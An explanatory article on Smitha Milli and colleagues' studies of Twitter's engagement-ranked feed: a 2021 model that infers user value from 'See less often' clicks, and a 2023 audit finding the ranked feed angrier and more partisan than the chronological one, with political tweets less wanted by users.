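# What Twitter users engage with and what they say they want: the evidence of Smitha Milli and colleagues

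## How feeds turn clicks and replies into a ranking

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform shows a user who opens its app or website. The simplest way to order the list is by time. Twitter did roughly that until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016, according to an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Users could still switch back to a reverse-chronological timeline, which shows the newest posts from the accounts they follow. Most large platforms now use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. This ranking is based on engagement signals, which are recorded actions on a post, such as a click, a like, a reply, a repost or time spent looking at it.

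Few users tell platforms directly what they want to see, so platforms use the signals they constantly collect as a guide. Smitha Milli and her co-authors have published two studies of how good a guide these signals are, both on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023). In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) built a statistical model inside the company that estimates whether a user values a post, using one kind of negative feedback as a reference point. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited the feed from outside. Participants rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall than the chronological one but rated its political tweets lower, though they still wanted most of the political tweets it showed them.

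Milli, of the University of California, Berkeley, did the 2021 work as an intern at Twitter with Luca Belli, a Twitter employee, and Moritz Hardt of Berkeley, a paid consultant to the company. Milli had moved to Cornell Tech by the time of the audit and worked on it with Micah Carroll and four other researchers from Berkeley and the University of Washington.

### The weighted sum

A platform wants advertising revenue and users who come back. An algorithm can't use these goals to choose which post to show one person at one moment, because nobody can trace that choice to its long-term result. A like or a click arrives at once and for each post separately, so in Narayanan's account, platforms use engagement as a proxy for the larger goals. Developers know that it is only a proxy and add other rules, but predicting engagement remains the core of the system.

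The calculation has three steps. For each candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that the company has chosen for that action. Then it adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, P(\text{action}_k)$$

Here *P* is the predicted chance of action *k* and *w* is its weight. Posts with higher scores go higher in the feed.

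On 31 March 2023 Twitter published the code of its recommender and, separately, the weights. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Narayanan called this the first time a major platform had released its engagement formula. According to the audit paper, Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

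The exact weights are less certain than the method. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, also values a like at half a retweet, but it values a reply at 27 retweets, or 75 if the tweet's author responds to it. Twitter had already changed the file once by the time Narayanan wrote, which would explain the difference. The code can't show which weights are correct. According to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a personal site that explains the code, it contains only placeholders, and the company can adjust every weight without releasing new code. Under both sets of weights, a reply counts at least 27 times as much as a like.

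A weight that heavy can put an unwelcome post on top. Suppose two posts compete for first place in a feed. One is a friend's account of a walking holiday, which the reader enjoys. The other is a stranger's jibe at the reader's home town, which annoys the reader and tempts them to reply. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are the ones Landian News lists.

| Post | Chance of a like (weight 0.5) | Chance of a retweet (weight 1.0) | Chance of a reply (weight 13.5) | Score |
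|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.335 |
| Stranger's jibe | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 + 0.01 + 1.08 = 1.10 |

The reader is fifteen times as likely to like the holiday post as the jibe, but the jibe scores more than three times as high, almost entirely because of the weight given to replies. If that weight were below about 2.6, with the other numbers unchanged, the holiday post would rank first.

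Twitter's formula also lowered a tweet's score according to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet". Narayanan welcomed the high weight on this prediction because it meant users could improve their feeds by spending some time on such clicks. But a penalty on a rare action has to be very large to affect the ranking. If the reader would click "not interested" on one such jibe in 200, and never on the holiday post, the penalty would need a weight of about 153 to give the two posts equal scores.

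Milli, Belli and Hardt stress that a sum also misses what actions imply in combination. The jibe's score rises by 13.5 times the probability of a reply, whether that reply is likely to come with a like or with a complaint.

In 2026, X still ranks posts by a weighted combination of predicted actions, but the predictions now come from a neural network adapted from the Grok language model. In the working weights that X published in August, copying a post's link counted forty times as much as a like (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026). In October, Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict how long users view a post and whether they finish reading it (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026). It is uncertain how this will affect what users see.

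### Why people engage with posts they do not value

A ranking of this kind relies on revealed preference, which is what an observer infers a person wants from their behavior. A stated preference is what a person says they want. In the audit, participants gave their stated preferences by answering, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it when using Twitter.

The 2021 paper gives three ordinary cases in which users engage with content they don't value. A user may reply to a post out of anger, click on an item only to find out more about it and learn that it was not worth the click, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. In each case the platform records the same engagement signal that a satisfied user would have left.

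Choosing a different signal tends to replace one of these problems with another. According to Narayanan, YouTube ranked videos by click rate until 2012, and uploaders responded with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. The company then switched to expected watch time, which helps with viewers who see the trick and leave after a few seconds but does little about those who stay for an hour and regret it. Narayanan has the same worry about using the time people spend pausing over a tweet while scrolling, because they cannot help staring at some things they would never share or answer. He thought Twitter's 2023 formula left this signal out.

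The audit paper gives a psychological version of this argument. It cites Agan and colleagues, who suggest that passive or impulsive behaviour is especially likely to reflect fast, intuitive thinking and its biases, which an algorithm trained on that behaviour would reproduce. It also cites Brady and colleagues, who say that people have learned to attend to prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional information, and that rankings built to capture attention exploit this habit.

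Engagement is still some evidence of what users value. As Milli and colleagues say in the 2021 paper, an explicit like is better evidence than a click that somebody values a post. But it is hard to say how much better, and a company that picks weights by hand has to make that judgment for every action on its list.

### Time spent as proof of satisfaction

Twitter had reasons to think its users were content. A post about Twitter's ranking system on the blog of TensorFlow (2019), Google's machine-learning software, reported that the company's metrics and user surveys both showed greater satisfaction when the best tweets came first. People also had more conversations and were more likely to return.

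Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) give the clearest account of an experiment in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*. They wanted to know whether researchers could skip randomized tests and simply compare users who had chosen different settings. They checked whether this comparison gave the same answers as four randomized tests that Twitter had run, each with millions of users.

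One test measured how the ranked timeline affected the minutes users spent on their timelines. Twitter randomly assigned some users to a control group that never received the ranked version. The treatment group received it by default but could switch to the chronological timeline. The researchers kept only users who visited at least once and used a single type of timeline throughout. To estimate the effect on people who stayed with the ranked version, they divided the difference in minutes between the two groups by the share of the treatment group that did not opt out.

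Ranking raised the time people spent on Twitter. The paper gives the direction of this effect but not its size, and it omits the period over which Twitter measured it because the company considered that figure sensitive. The paper says the experiments had run long enough to make novelty an unlikely explanation. Dropping people who moved between timelines slightly weakens the comparison, because only users in the treatment group could move, so the remaining groups are not quite a random split.

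The simple comparison gave the opposite answer. Users who had opted out of ranking spent more time on their timelines than users who had kept it, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for twelve characteristics, such as the age of the account and the number of followers. Milli and colleagues offer two explanations, but could not distinguish between them with their data. Ranking may suit the average user, while the few who opt out (between one and ten per cent in each of the four tests) have a better time without it. Or the people who find the setting may be heavy users who would spend long hours on Twitter with or without ranking.

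The experiment shows that ranking keeps the average user on Twitter for longer. To conclude that ranking also makes users more satisfied, we have to assume that people stay longer when they are having a better time. This is a natural assumption, and the same paper makes it in a worked illustration where a better experience leads a user to spend more time on the platform. Milli's team was more careful in the later audit. They said that users' revealed preferences, as measured by time spent, appear to favour the ranked feed, and they treated what users would say about the feed as a separate question.

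### Impulsive and reflective choice

Michael Ekstrand and Martijn Willemsen raised this objection before either study, in their 2016 paper *Behaviorism Is Not Enough*. They argued that designers of recommender systems build and evaluate their products by watching what users do, and neglect what users say about the items, the system and the control they want over it. Their best example is someone who is trying to change, such as a person who wants to become fitter. That person's record is full of choices they hope to stop making, so a system that learns only from the record will keep offering more of the same.

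Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan later turned this kind of worry into a formal model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). Users in the model have two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one reflective, and the impulsive side can keep a session going when the reflective side would have stopped. The platform is designed only to make users better off, but all it can observe is engagement. As a result, users may have long sessions from which they get very little, and a series of changes may steadily raise engagement until people suddenly quit altogether. Whether more engagement is good for users depends on what kind of content produced it.

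This model predicts a rise in minutes like the one at Twitter both if the ranked feed had become more useful and if it had become harder to put down. A theoretical model cannot show which happened. It does rule out the common defence that a company with good intentions and enough behavioural data would work out what users want.

A plausible rival interpretation is that people want what they engage with, and surveys record their aspirations. If someone says they would like fewer quarrels and more science but reads the quarrels every evening, their reading is arguably better evidence of what they want. Their survey answer commits them to nothing and may describe the person they would like to be. In the audit paper, Milli and colleagues concede that a ranked feed might contain more emotional posts than a chronological one because users prefer the more emotional posts from accounts they follow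 and have no other way to select them. They also recall the theory that YouTube's recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" to extreme channels. Later studies found that viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which looks more like demand.

Defenders of stated preference can accept the word "aspirations". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) says platforms should aim to serve users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". The dispute is then partly about whether users' judgment while scrolling or their judgment on reflection should count, which no experiment can decide. Some of the dispute is open to evidence, though. If people simply want what they engage with, few should regret the time they spend or feel that they have lost control of it, and the institute proposes surveying users about both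 as a check on platforms. The kind of question also matters, because respondents have less room to answer with an aspiration when asked about a particular tweet they have just read than when asked "Do you want less politics?"

Some recorded actions, such as following an account, switching off the ranked timeline or asking to see less of something, are usually deliberate rather than impulsive. The Knight-Georgetown Institute regards such settings and controls as the most robust evidence, where it exists, of what users want in the long run, but only a fraction of users ever use them. Milli, Belli and Hardt chose one such action, a click on "See less often", and tried to work out from it how well all the more common signals indicate what users want.

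## Inferring value from a single negative signal (2021)

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli and colleagues tried to learn from data how much each action should count, instead of setting the weights by hand. They started from measurement theory, which social scientists use to study things they cannot observe directly, such as political ideology or quality of life. Social scientists treat each of these as a hidden variable and infer it from what they can observe.

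Here the hidden variable is value, written V. It equals 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. The aim is to estimate

$$P(V=1 \mid \text{all behaviours})$$

which is the probability that the user values the item, given everything the user did with it. A platform could use this probability as the target for its ranking system, in place of the weighted sum. It could also re-estimate the model as habits change. When Twitter began to play videos automatically, for example, watching one presumably became weaker evidence of interest. With hand-picked weights, somebody has to notice such a change and correct for it.

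### The anchor and its assumptions

Records of clicks and replies cannot show how either relates to value, because value appears nowhere in the records. The researchers therefore needed an anchor variable, meaning one action whose relation to value they could assume. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on an item they value:

$$P(V=1 \mid \text{See less often}=1)=0$$

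A like seems a less natural anchor because, as the researchers point out, people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

The choice of anchor partly determines what "value" means in the model. With this anchor, an action counts as a sign of value if the people who take it rarely go on to ask for less of the same. Milli and colleagues present this dependence on the anchor as a strength, because designers have to state what they are trying to measure.

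The model also has to specify how the actions depend on each other. The researchers did this with a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those that directly depend on it. For instance, an arrow from clicking to replying reflects that a user has to reach a tweet before replying to it.

The method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

1. The button carries information about value whatever else the user did. Among people who took the same other actions, those who value the item and those who don't must press it at different rates.
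2. No other action depends on the button. This is reasonable if pressing it is usually the last thing a user does with an item.
3. Once someone has pressed the button, their earlier steps towards it, such as clicking on the item, add no further information about value.

If nobody ever presses the button on something they value, the last assumption holds automatically, so the inference depends heavily on the zero in the equation above.

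### From button presses to value

Take any combination *b* of the other actions, such as "clicked and replied", and let A be the button. The data show how often *b* occurs with a press (A=1) and without one (A=0). Each of these frequencies mixes valued and unvalued items:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} P(b,A=0)\\ P(b,A=1)\end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} P(A=0\mid b,V=0) & P(A=0\mid b,V=1)\\ P(A=1\mid b,V=0) & P(A=1\mid b,V=1)\end{pmatrix}
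\begin{pmatrix} P(b,V=0)\\ P(b,V=1)\end{pmatrix}
$$

The researchers can observe the left-hand column and want to find the right-hand one. If they know the matrix in the middle, they can invert it to solve for the right-hand column. The first assumption is that people press the button at different rates on valued and unvalued items, which ensures that the inverse exists.

Because the researchers assumed that nobody presses the button on a valued item, the bottom-right entry is zero. The bottom row then reduces to a division:

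$$P(b,V=0)=\frac{P(b,A=1)}{P(A=1\mid b,V=0)}$$

The number of items people do not value equals the number of button presses divided by the rate at which people press the button on such items. That rate is hard to find.

### A worked example

The data came from three days of push notifications on Twitter, not from the home feed. Twitter's machine-learning system selected the notifications, which announced, for example, that several accounts had just liked a tweet. Users typically got fewer than one a day. They could open a notification from the phone's home screen or click on it in the app's notifications tab, and then reply, like, retweet or just read. The tab also had a "See less often" option, which users could press without first clicking on the notification.

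An invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose Twitter sends 1,000 notifications, and users do not value 500 of them. Users click on 400. They select "See less often" on ten, always after clicking. They reply to 50, and select "See less often" on one of those 50.

A simple model would leave out the link between clicking and the button and spread the ten presses over all 500 unvalued notifications, for a rate of 10/500 = 0.02. One press among the replies would then imply 1/0.02 = 50 unvalued replies, which is all of them, so the probability that a user values a notification they replied to would be zero. For clicks, ten presses would imply 500 unvalued notifications among the 400 that users clicked, which is impossible.

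The mistake is to ignore that people press the button mostly after a click, and that every reply also follows a click. Suppose that users don't value 100 of the 400 notifications they click. The rate of presses among those is 10/100 = 0.1, so one press implies ten replies to unvalued notifications. The other 40 replies are to notifications that users value, so the estimated probability that a user values a notification they reply to rises from zero to 0.8.

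### What the model found

Milli and colleagues ran into the same problem with the real data. They compared three versions of the network. The first treats all actions as independent once value is known. The second includes the steps that the app requires, such as clicking or opening before replying, but has no arrows from clicking and opening to the button. The full model adds those arrows. The table gives the estimated probability, after each action, that a user values a notification. The probability is 0.5 when nothing is known.

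| Action | Independent actions | No click or open links to the button | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out of notifications | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clicking on the notification in the tab | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening it from the home screen | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Many active minutes in the app afterwards | 0 | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Watching a video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Lingering over 6 seconds | 0 | 0.264 | 0.802 |
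| Clicking a link | 0 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingering over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |
| Liking | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeting | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quoting the tweet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Many of the zeros in the first column replace negative numbers, which cannot be probabilities and are a sign that the independence assumption is wrong. The second version avoids most of these, but eight of the twelve actions other than opting out still lower the estimate below 0.5, which would make opening a notification evidence against valuing it. The researchers found that users were more likely to press the button after clicking or opening, probably because they wanted to see the tweet before judging it. Once the network includes that link, every action except opting out raises the estimate.

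The full model also captures combinations that a weighted sum would miss. Many active minutes in the app are strong evidence of value if the user opened the notification from the home screen (0.906), but weaker evidence if they clicked on it in the tab (0.641). The researchers reason that a user in the tab was already in the app, so the notification may have had little to do with the time they spent there.

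These numbers are more useful as an ordering than as literal percentages. The researchers assumed the starting figure of 0.5 because they wanted a score for ranking and thought a different figure would only rescale it. Twitter's 2023 feed weights imply a quite different ordering, with replies far above likes. In the paper's ordering, the two are almost equal, with likes slightly ahead.

### The estimate behind the click links

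The worked example supposed that 100 clicked notifications were unvalued. For real notifications, the researchers had to estimate this number, and they could not get it from the button. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. In a footnote, they assume that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They then use the click rate on random notifications as the click rate on unvalued ones. In the example, a rate of 20 per cent would give 100 clicks on 500 unvalued notifications.

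The scores for clicking and opening therefore come from this comparison, not from the button. By the same arithmetic, a score of 0.652 for a click implies that users clicked on random notifications about 70 per cent as often as on chosen ones. It is hard to believe that they valued none of the random ones.

In the example, if users valued a fifth of the random notifications and the click rates stayed the same, about 33 of the clicked notifications would be unvalued and the score for a reply would rise from 0.8 to 0.93. The score could also be too high. Milli and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to win clicks may choose notifications that people click on for reasons other than value. If that raised the number of unvalued clicks from 100 to 150, the score for a reply would fall to 0.7. Replies would still score higher than clicks in either case, because the same rate applies to both.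 An error in this assumption would therefore affect the size of the scores more than their order.

### Angry replies and silent dislike

The order depends on a different assumption, that a user who replied to an unwelcome tweet is just as likely to press "See less often" as a user who only clicked on it. The researchers made this assumption when they drew the network without an arrow from replying to the button.

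This is doubtful for angry replies, which the researchers give as an example of engagement without value. Someone who has just told a stranger off may feel no need to press the button as well, or may want to see the stranger's answer. Suppose that in the example such people press it half as often, at a rate of 0.05. The single press would then represent 20 unvalued replies instead of ten, and the score for a reply would drop to 0.6, below the 0.75 for a click. The score of 0.932 in the real data shows that people seldom press the button when they reply, but not whether they are satisfied. The perfect score for quote tweets has the same weakness. The formula gives exactly 1 when nobody presses "See less often" on a notification whose tweet they quoted, but people also quote tweets to mock them.

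Long reading times raise a similar problem. Lingering for more than 20 seconds scores 0.991, higher than a like. But a user who stays on impulse, as in the model from *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, may not ask to see less content like it, even if they later regret the time. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) allow for this in their model of user choice in *Recommendation and Temptation*. They assume that temptation can sway both explicit feedback and the decision to consume an item, but that the feedback better reflects the item's real worth.

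Data from another platform show how much dislike may go unrecorded. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of activity by 27,000 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. About 29 per cent of the users flagged at least one video as unwanted or reported it, and more than 95 per cent of those who did flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the videos they saw. Almost 9 per cent flagged a video on a second viewing after letting it pass the first time. This suggests that some of them had disliked it the first time, although the repetition itself may have annoyed them. People also watched flagged and unflagged videos for about the same share of their length. That fits poorly with a near-perfect score for lingering, though a video that starts by itself differs from a notification that somebody chose to open.

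The method can work even when people rarely press the button. It divides by the rate of pressing because most unhappy users stay silent. If users press the button for one in ten items they don't value, for example, ten presses imply a hundred such items. Problems arise when silence is more common after some actions than others, or when the few people who press the button are unlike everyone else. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Most said that only a few per cent of their users use ranking controls other than following accounts. Some people also use such controls tactically, such as by reporting posts to bury them.

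A press also may not always mean the item had no value. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit (2025)*, 21 participants said they marked posts "Not interested" to tell the algorithm that they did not want similar content in future. A person might do this after enjoying one post on a subject and deciding that one was enough. With push notifications, the user may also object to the interruption rather than the tweet.

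Still, there is good evidence that negative feedback carries information about quality. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Milli, found that platforms' negative controls often match users' survey answers about individual posts. They cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2022 in which adding a prediction of dislike to the ranking raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth users' time by 3.3 per cent and cut the spread of "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 per cent. This supports using such a button in ranking, but does not show that platforms can use it to infer what a reply or a long pause means.

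### Evidence of validity

To judge whether their measure captures value, the researchers turned to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook that lists five kinds of evidence:

- **Content:** whether the recorded actions are rich enough to capture value at all. Clicks alone would not be.
- **Cognitive processes:** whether people act for the reasons the model assumes, which researchers could check by interviewing them.
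- **Internal structure:** whether the variables in the model relate to each other as expected.
- **Relations with other variables:** whether the scores predict, for example, what users say in surveys about the content they value.
- **Consequences:** what happens when a platform ranks by the measure. If more users complained or left, the designers would have reason to revise it.

Milli and colleagues tested only the model's internal structure. They expected every action except opting out to raise the estimate of value, and a like to raise it more than a click. The full model met both expectations. It also ranked opting out of notifications lowest, although they had not specified that opting out was a bad sign.

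But this is a weak test, because the researchers had used the same expectations to build the model. They added the arrows from clicking and opening after the earlier version gave results that looked wrong. The data independently support these arrows, since users were more likely to press the button after a click. Still, because the researchers adjusted the model until its results looked sensible, those results are little further evidence that the model is right. The test also could not have caught the problem with angry replies, because the researchers expected replies to score high.

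The researchers left out engagement metrics on purpose. If value differs from engagement, they argue, a rise or fall in engagement cannot show whether they have measured value well. That is a good reason to leave out clicks, but not surveys. They could have asked a few thousand users whether they valued particular notifications and compared the answers with the model's scores, but they report no such check.

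### Use at Twitter and later work

There is no public evidence that Twitter ever used the model to choose notifications. The researchers fitted it to data from millions of people and thank a colleague for helping to apply it "at scale at Twitter", but they report no live ranking test. An undated help page, X's *Notifications Recommendations*, describes a more conventional system. For regular users, it ranks posts by the predicted chance that the user will open the notification and then engage. For new and occasional users, it favours posts likely to lead to reposts, replies, quotes and active minutes, and heavily penalises those likely to lead to dislikes and abuse reports. The code that X has published also describes a model that predicts opening and engagement, and neither description mentions a hidden value variable.

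No one seems to have published a critique of the anchor method specifically. The closest thing comes from Milli herself, who wrote *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) with Pierson and Garg. They call automated approaches of this kind "intriguing" but give two reasons why platforms might prefer simple weights. Staff can understand and adjust simple weights more easily, and people may be better than these models at allowing for publishers who change their posts to attract whichever signal the platform rewards.

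The same paper uses a simpler version of the anchor idea, with Facebook's "love" reaction as the anchor. The researchers scored each of the other reactions by how closely it tracked "love" across links shared on Facebook, and gave less weight to reactions that were hard to predict. They then re-ranked popular links from 2017. Compared with the weights Facebook used at the time, theirs produced more value by their own measure, less misinformation, and links to better-quality sites. The gain in value is partly due to the definition, since "love" determines what counts as value. The other two results use fact-checkers' verdicts and expert ratings of websites, so they provide a check from outside the model, which the 2021 study lacked. No user said whether the new ranking was better, though the researchers note that a platform could measure value by asking users.

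## Auditing Twitter's feed against what users said they wanted (2023)

The 2021 model inferred what users valued from the buttons they pressed, but for the 2023 audit Milli and colleagues asked users directly. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, and the journal *PNAS Nexus* published the results in March 2025.

### Two feeds for the same person

The study ran from 11 to 27 February 2023 on CloudResearch Connect, a site where people do online tasks for pay. Participants were US adults who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a Chrome extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed while covering the page so they could not read it. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. The researchers left out advertisements and private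 tweets.

Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. They may sometimes have guessed, since 43 per cent of the ranked tweets came from accounts they did not follow, compared with 31 per cent (mostly retweets) of the chronological ones. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets were in both feeds, and participants rated those only once.

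For every tweet, participants judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy its author was, and how the tweet made them feel. If they thought a tweet was about a political or social issue, they also judged which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and right. Finally, they answered the stated-preference question with "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

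The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take it once in each of four periods. After the researchers excluded anyone who misjudged two test tweets with an obvious political leaning, they had 1,730 responses from 806 people.

For each question, they took a participant's average rating of the ranked tweets and subtracted the average for the chronological ones. They then averaged these differences over all *N* participants:

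$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\left(\bar Y_u^{\,\text{ranked}}-\bar Y_u^{\,\text{chronological}}\right)$$

Each person counts once, however often they took the survey. Because everyone rated both feeds, someone who sees anger in most tweets raises the average for both and has little effect on the difference between them.

To compare questions with different scales, the researchers divided each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of participants' average scores in the chronological timeline. On a scale from 0 to 4, ratings of the tweet author's anger were about 0.19 points higher in the ranked feed. The SD was about 0.4 points, so the effect was 0.47 SD. This unit can make a difference look large, because averages over ten or more tweets vary less than scores for single tweets. The published spread of answers suggests an SD of about 0.9 points for single tweets, which would make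 the effect about 0.2 SD.

### An angrier and more partisan feed

| Measure | Chronological average | Ranked average | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.352 | 0.545 | 0.47 |
| Author's sadness (0 to 4) | 0.293 | 0.378 | 0.22 |
| Author's anxiety (0 to 4) | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.23 |
| Author's happiness (0 to 4) | 1.307 | 1.330 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship (0 = moderate, 2 = far left or far right) | 0.151 | 0.202 | 0.24 |
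| Out-group animosity (0 = no, 1 = yes) | 0.085 | 0.116 | 0.24 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side (-2 to 2) | -0.108 | -0.147 | -0.17 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side (-2 to 2) | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.08 |

Most tweets in both feeds expressed no anger, but the share that did rose from 18 per cent in the chronological feed to 26 per cent in the ranked one. The difference was clearer among political tweets, where the share expressing anger rose from 52 to 62 per cent and the share expressing out-group animosity rose from 37 to 44 per cent. The survey mistakenly offered five possible answers about animosity for some tweets and two for others, so the researchers counted any answer above "not at all" as animosity, even if it indicated only slight hostility.

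The researchers hypothesized that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious, because platforms test whether their algorithms bring users back, and users seemed more likely to come back if they felt good. Readers did feel slightly happier (0.12 SD), but they also felt angrier (0.27 SD), sadder (0.09 SD) and more anxious (0.12 SD). After political tweets, only their anger rose significantly.

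### What users said they wanted

| Answer | All tweets, chronological | All tweets, ranked | Political tweets, chronological | Political tweets, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

In the main estimate, the ranked feed scored 0.06 SD higher for all tweets and 0.18 SD lower for political ones. If "yes" scores 1 and "no" scores -1, the percentages for political tweets imply a fall of about 0.10, compared with 0.065 on the same scale in the main estimate. The main estimate weights every participant equally and includes only people with political tweets in both feeds, while the percentages probably give more weight to people who saw many political tweets.

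Participants were less likely to want the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose than the newest political tweets from accounts they followed. It would be an overstatement to say that the algorithm amplified what users did not want, because participants wanted most of the political tweets it chose and rejected fewer than a quarter of them. Across all tweets, they rejected the same share in the ranked and chronological feeds. The ranked feed did worse on politics but better overall, so it must have done better on everything else. Milli and colleagues write in their discussion that the algorithm "does not cater to users' stated preferences", which fits the political tweets better than the whole feed.

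The researchers suggest that users disliked the political tweets because they were angrier and more hostile. But for left-leaning participants, who made up 77 per cent of the sample, the ranked feed also had a larger share of right-leaning tweets, at 16 per cent of political tweets compared with 8 per cent in the chronological feed. Some participants may have said "no" because of the other side's views rather than the tone. When the researchers later built a simulated feed from the tweets that participants wanted most, it included fewer from the other side.

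### The participants and their judgments

The sample was not typical of Twitter users. Fifty-three per cent of participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33 per cent of regular Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey, and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 43 per cent in the survey. Participants also had to be willing to install an unfamiliar browser extension for payment. Comparing each person's two feeds does not solve this problem, because the algorithm's effect may differ between groups.

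The main political effects were significant for both left-leaning and right-leaning participants when the researchers analysed the two groups separately. Both groups felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets, but the effects differed in size. The share of political tweets expressing animosity rose from 34 to 43 per cent for left-leaning participants, but only from 45 to 48 per cent for right-leaning ones. If the study had included equal numbers from each side, the overall rise would probably have been closer to six points than seven.

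A second objection is that a feed could score higher on the political measures just by containing more political tweets. Participants answered the political questions only for tweets they considered political, and the researchers gave all other tweets a score of zero for partisanship, animosity and feelings towards each side. This is unlikely to explain much of the result, because the two feeds contained similar numbers of political tweets. The share of political tweets that readers considered moderate also fell from 41 to 34 per cent.

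Readers may also misjudge other people's anger or hostility, especially when they disagree with them. To check for this, Milli and colleagues gave the same questions about the tweets to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Its labels produced effects similar to those from readers' answers for anger (0.55 SD), partisanship (0.19 SD) and animosity (0.25 SD). GPT-4 was given only the text, without pictures or linked pages, and it has biases of its own, but these are unlikely to match each participant's political loyalties. The check covers only what the tweets expressed, so the findings on what readers felt or wanted rest on their answers alone.

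Ten tweets are a small part of what people read in a session, which Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, put at about 30 tweets. Milli and colleagues found similar results whether they used the first five tweets or all ten, but they have no data on tweets further down. Participants also had to consider every tweet, whereas people scrolling through Twitter skip many and may remember only one or two. Participants may also have tired of the questions, but because the order was random, fatigue should have affected both feeds about equally and would be more likely to obscure a difference than to create one.

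### The comparison feed

The chronological timeline is a sensible comparison because Twitter offered it as an alternative and it reflects whom people chose to follow. But it over-represents the accounts that post most often, which are usually news organisations. Tweets from Reuters appeared 532 times in participants' chronological feeds and 14 times in their ranked ones. The ranked feed could look angrier partly because it contains fewer news headlines. The audit is therefore good evidence of what changes when a user switches feeds, but weaker evidence of whether the algorithm ranks an angry tweet above a calm one from the same person.

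Past recommendations also shape the chronological feed, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) later found direct evidence of this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists. In a small subsample, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was then 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched than for those who had not.

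The algorithm may also affect what people write. If they learn that angry tweets reach more people, they may post more of them, and those tweets will appear in both feeds. Comparing the two feeds would miss this part of the algorithm's influence, so the audit may well understate its long-term effect on content.

### Elon Musk's share of the feed

Factors other than engagement may also have shaped the ranked feed. Elon Musk had bought Twitter in October 2022, and Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in participants' ranked feeds but 151 times in their chronological ones. The next most common account in the ranked feeds, the US president's, appeared 295 times. During the study, the newsletter *Platformer* reported that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. Milli and colleagues write that their data seem to show abnormally high amplification.

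Musk's tweets made up about 8 per cent of the ranked feeds and 1 per cent of the chronological ones. This is not enough to explain the increase in anger. Even if every extra tweet from Musk had been angry, the share of angry tweets would have risen by about six points, but it rose by nearly eight. The stated-preference result for political tweets is more vulnerable, because there were far fewer political tweets. If participants marked many of Musk's tweets as political and did not want them, his tweets could account for much of the fall. The paper's robustness checks do not include a comparison without Musk's tweets, although the data are public.

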